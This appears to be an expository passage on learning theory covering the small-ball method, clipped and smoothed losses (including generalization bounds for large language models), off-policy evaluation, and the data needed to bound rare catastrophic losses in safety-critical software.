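$$\Pr[\,|g(x)| \ge \kappa\|g\|\,] \ge \beta.$$

A class satisfies the small-ball condition if the difference between any two of its predictors does, with the same constants. For any fixed $g$ that satisfies the condition, a standard binomial bound shows that at least $\beta n/2$ of the $n$ examples have $|g(x_i)| \ge \kappa\|g\|$, except with probability at most $e^{-\beta n/8}$. When this holds, the average of $g^2$ over the examples is at least $\beta\kappa^2\|g\|^2/2$. The proof uses only the number of examples that reach the threshold $\kappa\|g\|$, so $g$ need not have any finite moment above the second.

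Comparable moments imply the condition. Suppose $\mathbb{E}[g^4] \le K\|g\|^4$ and take any $u$ between 0 and 1. Values of $|g|$ below $u\|g\|$ contribute at most $u^2\|g\|^2$ to the second moment, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the contribution of the rest:

$$\|g\|^2 \le u^2\|g\|^2 + \sqrt{K}\,\|g\|^2\sqrt{\Pr[\,|g| \ge u\|g\|\,]}.$$

Rearranging gives $\Pr[\,|g| \ge u\|g\|\,] \ge (1-u^2)^2/K$, a form of the Paley–Zygmund inequality. For a normal variable, $K = 3$, and with $u = 1/2$ the bound is 0.19, while the true probability is 0.62. Any moment of order above 2 can replace the fourth, and the weaker condition that $\|g\|$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\mathbb{E}|g|$ is also enough. The constants do not depend on the number of inputs for linear predictors whose inputs are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and a common bound on some moment of order above 2.

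Tropp (2014), in *Convex Recovery of a Structured Signal from Independent Random Linear Measurements*, gives a clean version for a whole set $E$ of functions with $\|g\| = 1$. Let $\mathfrak R_n$ be the Rademacher complexity of $E$, and let $Q$ be the smallest value of $\Pr[|g| \ge 2\tau]$ over $E$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t^2/2}$, every $g$ in $E$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i)^2} \;\ge\; \tau Q - 2\mathfrak R_n - \frac{\tau t}{\sqrt n}.$$

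The left side is at least the average of $|g|$, which is at least $\tau$ times the fraction of examples with $|g| \ge \tau$. To control this fraction for all $g$ at once, the proof replaces the jump at $\tau$ with a ramp that rises from 0 at $\tau$ to 1 at $2\tau$. The classical tools now apply to this bounded count of large values, McDiarmid's inequality because the ramp lies in $[0,1]$ and the contraction argument because the ramp's slope is at most $1/\tau$.

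For linear predictors with ten independent standard normal inputs, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.375$, the right-hand side is 0.098 at a failure probability of 0.05 and 0.087 at $10^{-6}$. The left-hand side is close to 1, so the constants are poor, but the bound hardly changes with the failure probability.

### Comparing the two terms

Because the class is convex, only the random fluctuation of the multiplier term can make the empirical loss of $h$ lower than that of $h^*$, as in a tournament. Suppose that the quadratic term is at least $c\|h-h^*\|^2$ whenever $\|h-h^*\| \ge r_Q$, and that the average of $\xi_i(h(x_i)-h^*(x_i))$ differs from its expectation by less than $\frac{c}{2}\|h-h^*\|^2$ whenever $\|h-h^*\| \ge r_M$. If $\|h-h^*\|$ exceeds both $r_Q$ and $r_M$, the quadratic term outweighs the fluctuation and $h$ has a larger empirical loss than $h^*$. Therefore $\|\hat h - h^*\| \le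 \max(r_Q, r_M)$.

Mendelson defines the two distances through random signs $\varepsilon_i$. For a constant $\gamma$, $r_Q(\gamma)$ is the smallest $r$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|h-h^*\|\le r}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i(h-h^*)(x_i)\right| \le \gamma r,$$

and $r_M(\gamma,\delta)$ is the smallest $r$ for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{\|h-h^*\|\le r}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\xi_i(h-h^*)(x_i)\right| \le \gamma r^2.$$

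The main theorem covers any closed convex class. Let $Q$ now be the smallest value of $\Pr[|g| \ge 2\tau\|g\|]$ over all differences $g$ between predictors. If $Q > 0$ and $\gamma < \tau^2Q/16$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta - 2e^{-nQ^2/2}$,

$$\|\hat h - h^*\| \le 2\max\left\{r_M\!\left(\gamma, \tfrac{\delta}{4}\right),\; r_Q\!\left(\tfrac{\tau Q}{16}\right)\right\}.$$

The term $r_Q$ does not depend on the noise, and it controls the error when noise is low. Mistakes then come from predictors that agree with $h^*$ on every sampled input but differ elsewhere. Mendelson calls the set of these predictors the version space. No learner can avoid its effect, because for some target in the class, any learner's error is at least a quarter of the version space's diameter with probability at least 1/2. When noise is high, $r_M$ is larger than $r_Q$, and it shrinks as the noise decreases.

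In linear regression with $d$ uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the first supremum has expectation at most $r\sqrt{d/n}$. When $n \ge d/\gamma^2$, this bound is at most $\gamma r$ for every $r$, so $r_Q = 0$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of the inputs, the second supremum is typically about $\sigma r\sqrt{d/n}$, so $r_M^2$ is of order $\sigma^2d/n$ for a fixed $\delta$.

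### An example where the classical bound ignores the noise

The two theories differ most clearly in Mendelson's bounded example, which has random signs as inputs, noise $\pm\sigma$, and linear predictors whose absolute coefficients sum to at most $R_0$. The classical bound leaves out $\sigma$ because its contraction step replaces the actual noise with its largest possible size. The table compares the two theories' bounds on $\|\hat h-h^*\|^2$ for $d = 1{,}000$ and $R_0 = 10$, with all unspecified constants set to one.

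| $n$ | Classical, any $\sigma$ | Small-ball, $\sigma = 1$ | Small-ball, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Small-ball, $\sigma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.5 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0 |

With 500 examples and 1,000 coefficients, many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, so an error of 0.28 remains even without noise. With 10,000 noise-free examples, the equations determine the coefficients and the error is zero, but the classical bound is still 1.7. Mendelson reports that, apart from the exact failure probability, the small-ball rates are the best any learner can achieve in this problem.

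### Confidence is still weak

Lecué and Mendelson (2014), in *Performance of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, state a version with explicit constants. The class consists of all linear combinations of $d$ given functions, and the noise is independent of the inputs with variance at most $\sigma^2$. If $n \ge 160{,}000\,d/\beta^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta-e^{-\beta^2n/4}$,

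$$R(\hat h) - R(h^*) \le \left(\frac{16}{\beta\kappa^2}\right)^2\frac{\sigma^2d}{\delta n}.$$

For normal inputs and $\kappa = 1$, $\beta$ is 0.317. The theorem then requires about 1.6 million examples per coefficient, and its leading constant is about 2,500. Its main contribution is the rate, since the best earlier theorem for this problem gave a rate no better than $d^3/n$ and required $n$ of order at least $d^4$.

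The factor $1/\delta$ comes from the noise, and Lecué and Mendelson prove that it cannot be improved when the noise is assumed only to have finite variance, even with normal inputs. If the noise is Catoni's three-valued variable with variance 1, then in about a fraction $\delta$ of samples one noise value equals $\pm\sqrt{n/\delta}$, which moves the coefficients by about $\sqrt{d/(n\delta)}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that single value has size 1,000 and produces ten times the typical error under normal noise of the same variance. Least squares fails in these samples even though the quadratic term is reliable in all of them, which is the problem tournaments were designed for.

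The noise can depend on the inputs under a stronger assumption. If every function in the class has a fourth moment of at most a fixed multiple of its squared second moment, and the noise has a finite fourth moment, the excess risk is again of order $d/n$ for fixed $\delta$. In Han and Wellner's example, noise of $\pm x$ makes least squares arbitrarily slow. This result does not cover that example because $x$ has an infinite fourth moment.

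### Predictors that rarely differ

The small-ball condition allows heavy tails, but it rules out predictors that differ only on rare examples, since $\beta$ cannot exceed the probability that they differ at all. Tropp likewise distinguishes heavy-tailed distributions, which the method can handle, from "spiky" ones, which it may not. In matrix completion, for example, each observation reveals one entry of a matrix, so two matrices that differ in one entry out of a million agree on almost every observation.

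Least squares can fail even when the data are bounded. Suppose the class contains every multiple of a function that is 1 on an event of probability $q$ and 0 elsewhere, and the outcome is always zero. If no sample point falls in the event, every multiple fits the sample perfectly, and least squares may return one with an arbitrarily large risk. Lecué and Mendelson prove that this failure can occur with probability as close to 1 as desired, even when the outcome and each of the $d$ given functions lie in $[-1,1]$.

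In other classes the condition gives a bound that is too large. *On optimality of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation* (Saumard, 2016) examines histograms, which are constant on each of $D$ equal bins. A function that is non-zero on only one bin forces $\beta \le 1/D$, so Lecué and Mendelson's bound becomes at least of order $D^3/n$. The true excess risk is of order $D/n$ when the noise is bounded. For $D = 100$ the bound is too large by a factor of at least 10,000. The bound is also too large for piecewise polynomials and compactly supported wavelets.

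Saumard found the Fourier basis more surprising, because sines and cosines are spread over the whole interval. But sums of them can form a narrow peak, so $\beta$ is of order $D^{-3/4}$ or lower and the bound is of order at least $D^{5/2}/n$. The paper leaves the exact order of $\beta$ open. Assuming comparable fourth moments instead does not help, because the constant can depend on the dimension, according to *Lecture Notes* (2019) on robust learning theory. For a single histogram bin, the ratio $K$ is $D$.

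This criticism applies only to the proof, since least squares performs well on these classes. Lecué and Mendelson anticipated that structured problems might need constants that depend on the direction, and Saumard uses such constants for the Fourier basis. If the target is smooth enough and $D$ grows slowly enough with $n$, only directions with good small-ball constants matter, and least squares achieves the rate $D/n$ with independent noise of finite variance.

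*Extending the small-ball method* (Mendelson, 2017) replaces the condition with a stable lower bound. With high probability, the average of $g^2$ must stay above $(1-\theta)\|g\|^2$ even after any $\ell$ of the $n$ examples are deleted. The proof first establishes this for a finite set of functions. It then extends the bound to every other function by comparing it with a nearby one in the set and discarding the few examples on which the two differ most.

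For a function with $|g| \le M$ and a fixed $\theta$, both $\ell$ and the exponent in the failure probability are of order $n\|g\|^2/M^2$. If $g$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, this quantity equals $nq$, the expected number of examples on which $g$ is non-zero. So rare differences are acceptable as long as the sample contains enough of them.

The new theorem answers much of Saumard's criticism. For histograms, $M$ is at most $\sqrt D\,\|g\|$, so the theorem's conditions hold once $n$ is at least a constant times $D^2$. The quadratic term is then at least a fixed fraction of its expected value, and Lecué and Mendelson's bound on the multiplier term gives an excess risk of order $\sigma^2D/(\delta n)$. The same calculation works for wavelets and the Fourier basis.

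For general bounded classes, however, the quadratic term now requires a complexity of at most a constant times $r^2/M$, where the original theorem requires $\gamma r$. This is the classical condition again, and the resulting error bound need not vanish as the noise does. The weaker guarantee is only partly an artifact of the proof. In the class of intervals where least squares fit one large noise value, predictors also differ on very small sets, and least squares converges more slowly than minimizing absolute error.

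Keeping nearly all of the quadratic term also helps with non-convex classes. If the excess risk of every $h$ is at least $\|h-h^*\|^2/B$, the expectation of the multiplier term can cancel up to a fraction $1-1/B$ of the quadratic term, so the proof has to keep more than that fraction. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* (2025) still uses the original condition, imposing it on the convex hull of the class.

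### Other losses

*Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (Mendelson, 2014) extends the method to convex losses $\ell(h(x)-y)$ and treats excess risk as well as distance. A Taylor expansion produces the same two terms, except that the slope of the loss at the residual of $h^*$ replaces the noise, and the curvature $\ell''$ multiplies the squared differences. If the curvature has a positive lower bound, the earlier argument carries over easily. The Huber loss has no curvature at large residuals, so its quadratic term requires a fixed share of examples on which the residuals are moderate and the two predictors differ noticeably.

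For convex losses with a bounded slope, such as the Huber loss, *Robust learning and complexity dependent bounds for regularized problems* (2019) replaces the small-ball condition with the assumption that the excess risk grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from $h^*$. This assumption has to hold only near $h^*$. *Statistical learning with Lipschitz and convex loss functions* (2018) shows that it can avoid the dimension-dependent constants that worsen the rates for squared error.

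### A good predictor with an unknown risk

Mendelson's main theorem bounds the distance from $\hat h$ to $h^*$, but not the risk of $h^*$. Consider linear regression with ten normal inputs and noise that equals $\pm1{,}000$ with probability 1/100,000 and zero otherwise. About 99% of samples of size 1,000 contain no noise. On those samples, least squares recovers the coefficients exactly, so $\hat h$ equals $h^*$, the best predictor in the class. Its empirical risk is zero, but its true risk is 10. An upper bound on the true risk still requires a known limit on the tail of the squared error.

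## What does a guarantee for a clipped loss say about the original loss?

A common way to get a risk bound for an unbounded loss is to clip it. The learner picks a level $B$, replaces every loss $L$ by $\min(L,B)$ and applies a theorem for losses in $[0,B]$. The theorem then holds, but only for the clipped loss. The risk itself has two parts:

$$R = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\min(L,B)]}_{R_B} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(L-B)_+]}_{T_B},$$

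where $(L-B)_+$ is $L-B$ when that is positive and zero otherwise.

Every theorem for bounded losses applies to the clipped risk $R_B$. Squared error is not Lipschitz on the whole real line, but clipping makes it Lipschitz with constant $2\sqrt B$, because $\min(u^2,B)$ is flat once $|u|$ exceeds $\sqrt B$.

The expected excess $T_B$ doesn't appear in the guarantee. If a loss rises from $2B$ to $1{,}000B$, the clipped sample, the clipped risk and the bound all stay the same. The guarantee still limits how often large losses occur, because Markov's inequality gives $\Pr[L \ge B] \le R_B/B$. If $R_B$ is at most 0.05 for $B = 10$, at most one example in 200 has a loss of 10 or more, but those losses could average 11 or 11 million.

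### Bounding the excess by a moment

The earlier moment bound for setting losses above $B$ to zero also covers clipping, which removes less:

$$T_B \le \frac{M_p}{B^{p-1}}.$$

For $p = 2$ there is a sharper bound with a one-line proof. Since $(L-2B)^2 \ge 0$, rearranging gives $L - B \le L^2/(4B)$, so

$$T_B \le \frac{M_2}{4B}.$$

This is an equality for a loss that is always either 0 or $2B$, so no better constant is possible.

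### Choosing B

A lower $B$ increases the bias $T_B$, and a higher $B$ lets a single loss move the average further. Let $\hat R_B$ be the average of the clipped losses. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R - \hat R_B \le \sqrt{\frac{2M_2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{M_2}{4B}, \qquad \hat R_B - R \le \sqrt{\frac{2M_2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{B\log(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The first bound combines the bias with the one-sided inequality for non-negative losses, which has no range term. The second is Bernstein's inequality, and it needs no bias term because clipping can only lower the mean. The last terms are equal when

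$$B = \sqrt{\frac{3nM_2}{4\log(2/\delta)}},$$

and the error in either direction is then at most $1.71\sqrt{M_2\log(2/\delta)/n}$. If the learner knows only a moment of order $p$ below 2, the same balancing gives the slower rate $n^{-(p-1)/p}$.

A learner who needs only an upper bound on one predictor's risk has no reason to clip, because letting $B$ go to infinity removes the bias from the first inequality. A guarantee for ERM also requires the second inequality, where clipping helps.

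The Pareto loss with tail $t^{-3}$ has $M_2 = 3$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $B = 78$ and an error bound of 0.057, including 0.0096 from the bias bound. The true expected excess above 78 is only 0.00008, so the moment bound overstates it more than a hundredfold. In about 98% of samples no loss reaches 78, so clipping changes nothing. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $B$ falls to 39 and the error bound is 0.11, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 8.7 for the plain average.

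### Fixed, growing and data-driven levels

With a fixed $B$, estimating $R_B$ requires no moment assumption, and the estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. But $T_B$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, so an upper bound on $R$ requires a separate bound on $T_B$.

If $M_2$ is finite, a clipping level that grows like $\sqrt n$ makes the bias vanish as $n$ grows. Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions*, use a version of this for linear regression with absolute error. They apply a Catoni-type function $\psi$ to each loss, at a scale that depends on $n$, $\delta$ and the richness of the class. One of the functions they allow is constant for large losses. With this function, ten coefficients, a coefficient vector of length at most 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, every error above 9.2 counts as 6.4 when $n = 10{,}000$, and every error above 78 counts as 54 when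 $n$ is a million.

The excess risk is of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ for $d$ coefficients and $n$ examples, even if inputs and outcomes both have heavy tails. The learner can run the method without knowing any moment. But the error bound contains the largest second moment of the loss in the class, so computing the bound requires a known limit on that moment.

Zhang and Zhou also show that clipping is sometimes unnecessary. If the inputs are bounded, ordinary ERM with absolute error has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, however heavy the tail of the outcomes is. Two predictors' losses on the same example differ by no more than their predictions do, so a huge outcome cancels when the losses are compared.

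A third option is to set $B$ at a quantile of the observed losses, as the trimmed mean does. This doesn't require knowing any moment of the loss, but the error bound is still a multiple of the unknown $\sigma$, and the clipped fraction has to shrink as $n$ grows. For the Pareto loss with tail $t^{-1.5}$, the 99th percentile is 21.5, and an average clipped there tends to 2.57 as $n$ grows, instead of the true mean of 3.

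### Log loss in language models

Smoothing a language model's predictions by mixing them with a uniform distribution over all $V$ tokens caps the log loss at $\log(V/a)$, where $a$ is the weight on the uniform distribution. For $V = 50{,}257$ and $a = 0.01$, the cap is 15.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The smoothed loss differs from the original loss clipped at $\log(V/a)$ by at most 0.7 nats. But smoothing changes the predictor and keeps the loss function, so a developer could deploy the smoothed model. Its log loss never exceeds 15.4 nats, so $T_B$ is zero for $B = 15.4$. Every token keeps at least a fraction $1-a$ of its original probability, so smoothing raises no loss by more than 0.01 nats. The guarantee for the smoothed model doesn't carry over to the original model, which has infinite risk if it gives probability zero to any token that can occur.

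For a single fixed model, the cap adds little to the bound. With 100,000 independent held-out sequences and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the smoothed model's risk to within 0.06 nats per token. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use a fixed mixing weight and measure complexity by the number of internal features that a model uses. They acknowledge that a plain Hoeffding bound on the frozen model would be tighter than theirs.

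The cap matters more when the bound has to cover every model that training might have produced, because the loss's range then multiplies a large complexity term, usually the length of a compressed description of the model. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* introduced smoothing to cap the loss in such a bound, with whole documents as the independent examples. The paper also discusses using each model's own maximum loss, but that maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers. A larger $a$ narrows the range but raises the average loss, so the method searches for the best value and counts the bits needed to specify it as part of the model's description.

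The resulting bound for a compressed GPT-2 was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compression was so severe that the model's loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The uncompressed model had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used individual tokens instead of documents, which gives a far larger $n$. They also trained a small extra layer to choose a different mixing weight for each token. Their bound was 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, stored at 2 bits per parameter, and 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Random guessing gives 14.97. These bounds cover new next tokens after contexts that already occur in the sample, but not new contexts.

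Finzi and colleagues keep this restriction and choose the mixing weight by a formula. Let $\mathcal C$ be, apart from a negligible term, the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Smoothing raises the average loss by about $-\log(1-a)$, and the cap adds $\mathcal C\log(V/a)$ to the bound. The sum is smallest near $a = \mathcal C/(1+\mathcal C)$. The bound on the gap between the smoothed, compressed model's risk and the original model's training loss is then

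$$\mathcal C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C} + \sqrt{2\mathcal C} + \text{(loss added by compression)},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies. In their typical case, with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, $\mathcal C$ is about 1/9 and the gap is about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11. The term $\mathcal C\log V$ contributes 1.2 nats and the smoothing term $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ contributes 0.47.

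Finzi and colleagues call the smoothing term pessimistic and warn that it will dominate if $\mathcal C$ keeps falling as models grow. Part of the problem is a simplification at the end of their proof, which replaces $(1+\mathcal C)\log(1+\mathcal C) + \mathcal C\log(1/\mathcal C)$ with $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$. This raises the term from 0.36 to 0.47 at $\mathcal C = 1/9$, and from 0.008 to 0.045 at $\mathcal C = 0.001$. Without the simplification, the smoothing term falls almost as fast as $\mathcal C$ itself, but the term $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}$ still falls only like a square root.

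The best current bounds use the same smoothing with a shorter description of the model. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) describes a model through its training. A student model generates candidate training data, a stronger teacher picks which candidates to use, and the code records only the picks. Describing the student takes roughly one bit per parameter when it is trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At exactly one bit per parameter, $\mathcal C$ would be 0.035, so the complexity term would be 0.38 nats and the smoothing term 0.26. The bound gets tighter as models grow, and it is tighter than the bound from 4-bit compression would be even if that compression did not degrade the model. It applies to the smoothed student, not to the teacher.

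### Clipped weights in off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would do. For instance, a website might have logged which advert it showed each visitor, the probability of showing it, and the reward $r$. Let $w$ be the probability of the logged action under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. The mean of $wr$ is the new rule's expected reward, but a few huge weights can dominate the sample average. The standard remedy is to replace $w$ with $\min(w,M)$ for some threshold $M$.

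Because the quantity is now a reward, capping it on average makes the new rule look worse than it is. This bias is in the safe direction, unlike the bias from clipping a loss, which makes a predictor look better than it is.

If rewards lie in $[0,1]$, the bias is at most $\mathbb{E}[(w-M)_+]$, which is at most $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/(4M)$ by the same one-line proof. Here the data can even provide a bound on the excess. If the old rule could take every action that the new one can, the weights have mean exactly 1, so

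$$\mathbb{E}[(w-M)_+] = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\min(w,M)].$$

The right-hand side contains only a bounded average, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. In the earlier example, the two rules have normal distributions with the same mean, and the standard deviation is 1 for the new rule and a smaller $s$ for the old one. With $M = 10$, the excess is 0.4% for $s = 0.75$ and 35% for $s = 0.3$. In the second case, the new rule's expected reward could be up to 0.35 above the capped value.

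If rewards are unbounded, a cap on the weights does not bound $wr$. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, limit the product instead. For a parameter $\lambda < 0$, their estimate is

$$\frac1\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda w_ir_i}\right).$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes the plain average. For other values, a huge $w_ir_i$ adds almost nothing to the sum. A single weighted reward can raise the estimate by only about $1/(|\lambda|n)$ when the others are near zero, as if the learner had clipped that weighted reward at $1/|\lambda|$.

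The theory assumes that rewards are non-negative and that, for some $p$ between 1 and 2, the $p$-th moment of $wr$ is at most $\nu$ for every rule under consideration. The bias is then at most $|\lambda|^{p-1}\nu/p$, which has the same form as the bias bound for clipping at $1/|\lambda|$. With $\lambda = -n^{-1/p}$ and a finite set of rules, the rule with the highest estimate falls short of the best one by an amount of order $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, the usual rate for heavy tails.

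A fixed $\lambda$ has the same drawback as a fixed $B$. In one of the paper's examples, $wr$ has a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 and mean 1, and $\lambda$ is $-0.1$. With ten observations, the estimate's mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 1.54 for the plain average. But as the number of observations grows, the estimate tends to 0.83 instead of the true mean of 1.

In the main simulation, both rules draw an action $x$ from a normal distribution with variance 0.25, with mean 0.5 for the new rule and 1 for the old rule. The reward is $e^{cx^2}$, with $c$ large enough that $wr$ has infinite variance. The table shows mean squared errors over 10,000 runs with 1,000 observations each.

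| Estimator | Lighter tail | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | 0.052 | 133.7 |
| Logarithmic smoothing of $wr$ | 0.013 | 0.776 |
| Log-sum-exponential | 0.009 | 0.670 |

The comparison is weak evidence about clipping in general, because the capped estimator limits only the weights. In this simulation $w = e^{1.5-2x}$, so the weight is small where the reward is largest. For $c = 1.4$ and $x = 3$, the weight is 0.011 and the reward is about 297,000. One such observation adds 3.3 to the average, and capping the weights does not reduce that contribution. Clipping the product $wr$ would have been a fairer comparison. Logarithmic smoothing, an earlier method that does limit this product, performs almost as well as the new estimator.

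Behnamnia and colleagues also trained decision rules on a handwritten-character dataset where the reward is 0 or 1, so only the weights can be large. Their estimator had the highest accuracy in five of ten settings, beating the next best of seven methods by 0.07 to 1.1 percentage points. It did best mainly when the logged probabilities or rewards were noisy. It is also smooth, which makes it easier to optimize than a capped weight, whose gradient is zero above the cap.

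### When is the clipped question the right one?

The main objection to clipping is that it changes the question. Take again the predictor that always has a loss of 1 and the one that has a loss of 1,000,000 once in 100,000 examples. Clipping at 100 lowers the second predictor's risk from 10 to 0.001, so a learner that minimizes the clipped loss will choose it, and more data only makes that choice more certain. For any predictor $h$ and the best predictor $h^*$,

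$$R(h) - R(h^*) \le R_B(h) - R_B(h^*) + T_B(h),$$

so a small clipped excess risk is useful only with a bound on $T_B(h)$. Since the learner chooses $h$ from the data, that bound has to hold for every predictor it might choose.

Clipping at $B$ is sound when other knowledge bounds the expected excess above $B$. That knowledge can be a known moment or the fact that importance weights average to 1. Smoothing a language model removes the excess. Sometimes the clipped loss is the one that matters to the user. For example, an insurer whose policy pays at most $B$ per claim loses exactly $\min(L,B)$, although someone else bears the rest.

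Choosing a bounded loss from the start avoids clipping but raises the same issue. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error of models that classify other models' answers as safe or unsafe. It uses the zero-one loss and the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. Both lie in $[0,1]$, so the guarantees need no smoothing and assume only that the data are independent and the answering model stays the same.

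But the Brier loss barely separates a judge that gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 from one that gives it one in a billion. The Brier losses are 0.998 and 1.000, while the log losses are 6.9 and 20.7 nats. The zero-one loss also counts every missed unsafe answer as 1, however much harm it could do. To limit harm, a bound on either loss must be combined with a separate limit on the harm one mistake can cause.

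## How much data does it take to bound a rare catastrophic loss?

Suppose that each use of a system causes a loss of $C$ with probability $q$, and no loss otherwise. The risk is then $Cq$. If $C$ is finite and known, the loss has a known range, so every theorem for bounded losses applies, but it may require an absurd amount of data. Take $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, a tolerated risk of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

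$$R \le \hat R + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Even if no trial produces a loss, this bound falls to 1 only after $n = C^2\log(20)/2 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{12}$ trials, which would take 47 years at a thousand trials per second.

### Counting catastrophes

A tester can instead treat the catastrophe as an event that either happens in a trial or doesn't. In $n$ independent trials, the probability that it never happens is $(1-q)^n \le e^{-qn}$. If $q$ is above $\log(20)/n$, this probability is below 5%. So a tester who sees no event can conclude, with 95% confidence, that

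$$q \le \frac{\log 20}{n} \approx \frac3n.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A risk of 1 corresponds to a $q$ of one in a million, so the tester needs about 3 million trials without an event, or 50 minutes of testing at the same speed. No valid method works with fewer trials, because if $q$ were just above one in a million, a smaller sample would have more than a 5% chance of containing no events.

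| Size of loss $C$ | Trials by Hoeffding's inequality | Clean trials by the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | 3 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 3 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of up to $C^2/4$, so its sample size grows with $C^2$. A loss of $C$ with probability $q$ has a variance of at most $C^2q$, which is $C$ times the risk. When the risk is 1, the variance is at most $C$, and the sample size grows in proportion to $C$.

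Bounding the risk, unlike bounding $q$, requires a known maximum for $C$. Clean trials cannot provide that maximum because they contain no catastrophe to measure. If a catastrophe actually causes a loss of 100 million, the same 3 million trials only show that the risk is at most 100.

A system has to be much safer than the tolerance to pass such a test reliably. If $q$ is one in ten million, the system has a 26% chance of at least one event in 3 million trials. For a 95% chance of passing, $q$ must be below one in 58 million. A test that allows one event needs 4.7 million trials. If a learner chooses a predictor from a million candidates because that predictor had no event on the same data, the union bound raises the requirement for a zero-event test from 3 million trials to 16.8 million.

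The tolerance here is per use. A system with a $q$ of one in a million causes an average of a thousand catastrophes in a billion uses. A tester needs $3N$ clean trials to be 95% confident that $N$ future uses will cause at most one catastrophe on average.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is a failure rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate, one such system has a probability of about 0.1 of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many such systems, they consider the requirement reasonable.

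For a constant failure rate, the rule of three requires $3 \times 10^9$ failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior distribution over the failure rate. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system survives another $t$ hours, after $t_0$ hours without failure, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

So the system has only an even chance of running for another $t_0$ hours without failure. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion.

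*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches the same conclusion for a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure takes $10^{10}$ hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel reduces this to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examine two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. Fitting a line to the logarithms of these probabilities, Butler and Finelli find that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs were removed. But even if the trend continued that far, the last of those bugs would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take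 about 340,000 years of testing.

The other is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million executions, and fail independently, two or more fail together only about three times in $10^{12}$. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Testing for independence at the required level has the original problem of needing too much data. Suppose each version fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour. If failures were independent, the joint rate would be near $10^{-10}$, but even if the true joint rate is $10^{-7}$, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure.

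### Evidence from outside the tests

The main reply is that assessors don't certify software from tests alone. They also consider how the developers worked, how simple the design is and how similar products have performed. In Bayesian terms, this evidence belongs in the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but doubt that such evidence is strong enough. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should still give the next product a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its environment, which may not match reality.

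Conservative Bayesian inference makes explicit what prior evidence contributes. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence justifies. The method then finds the prior consistent with these beliefs that least supports the reliability claim.

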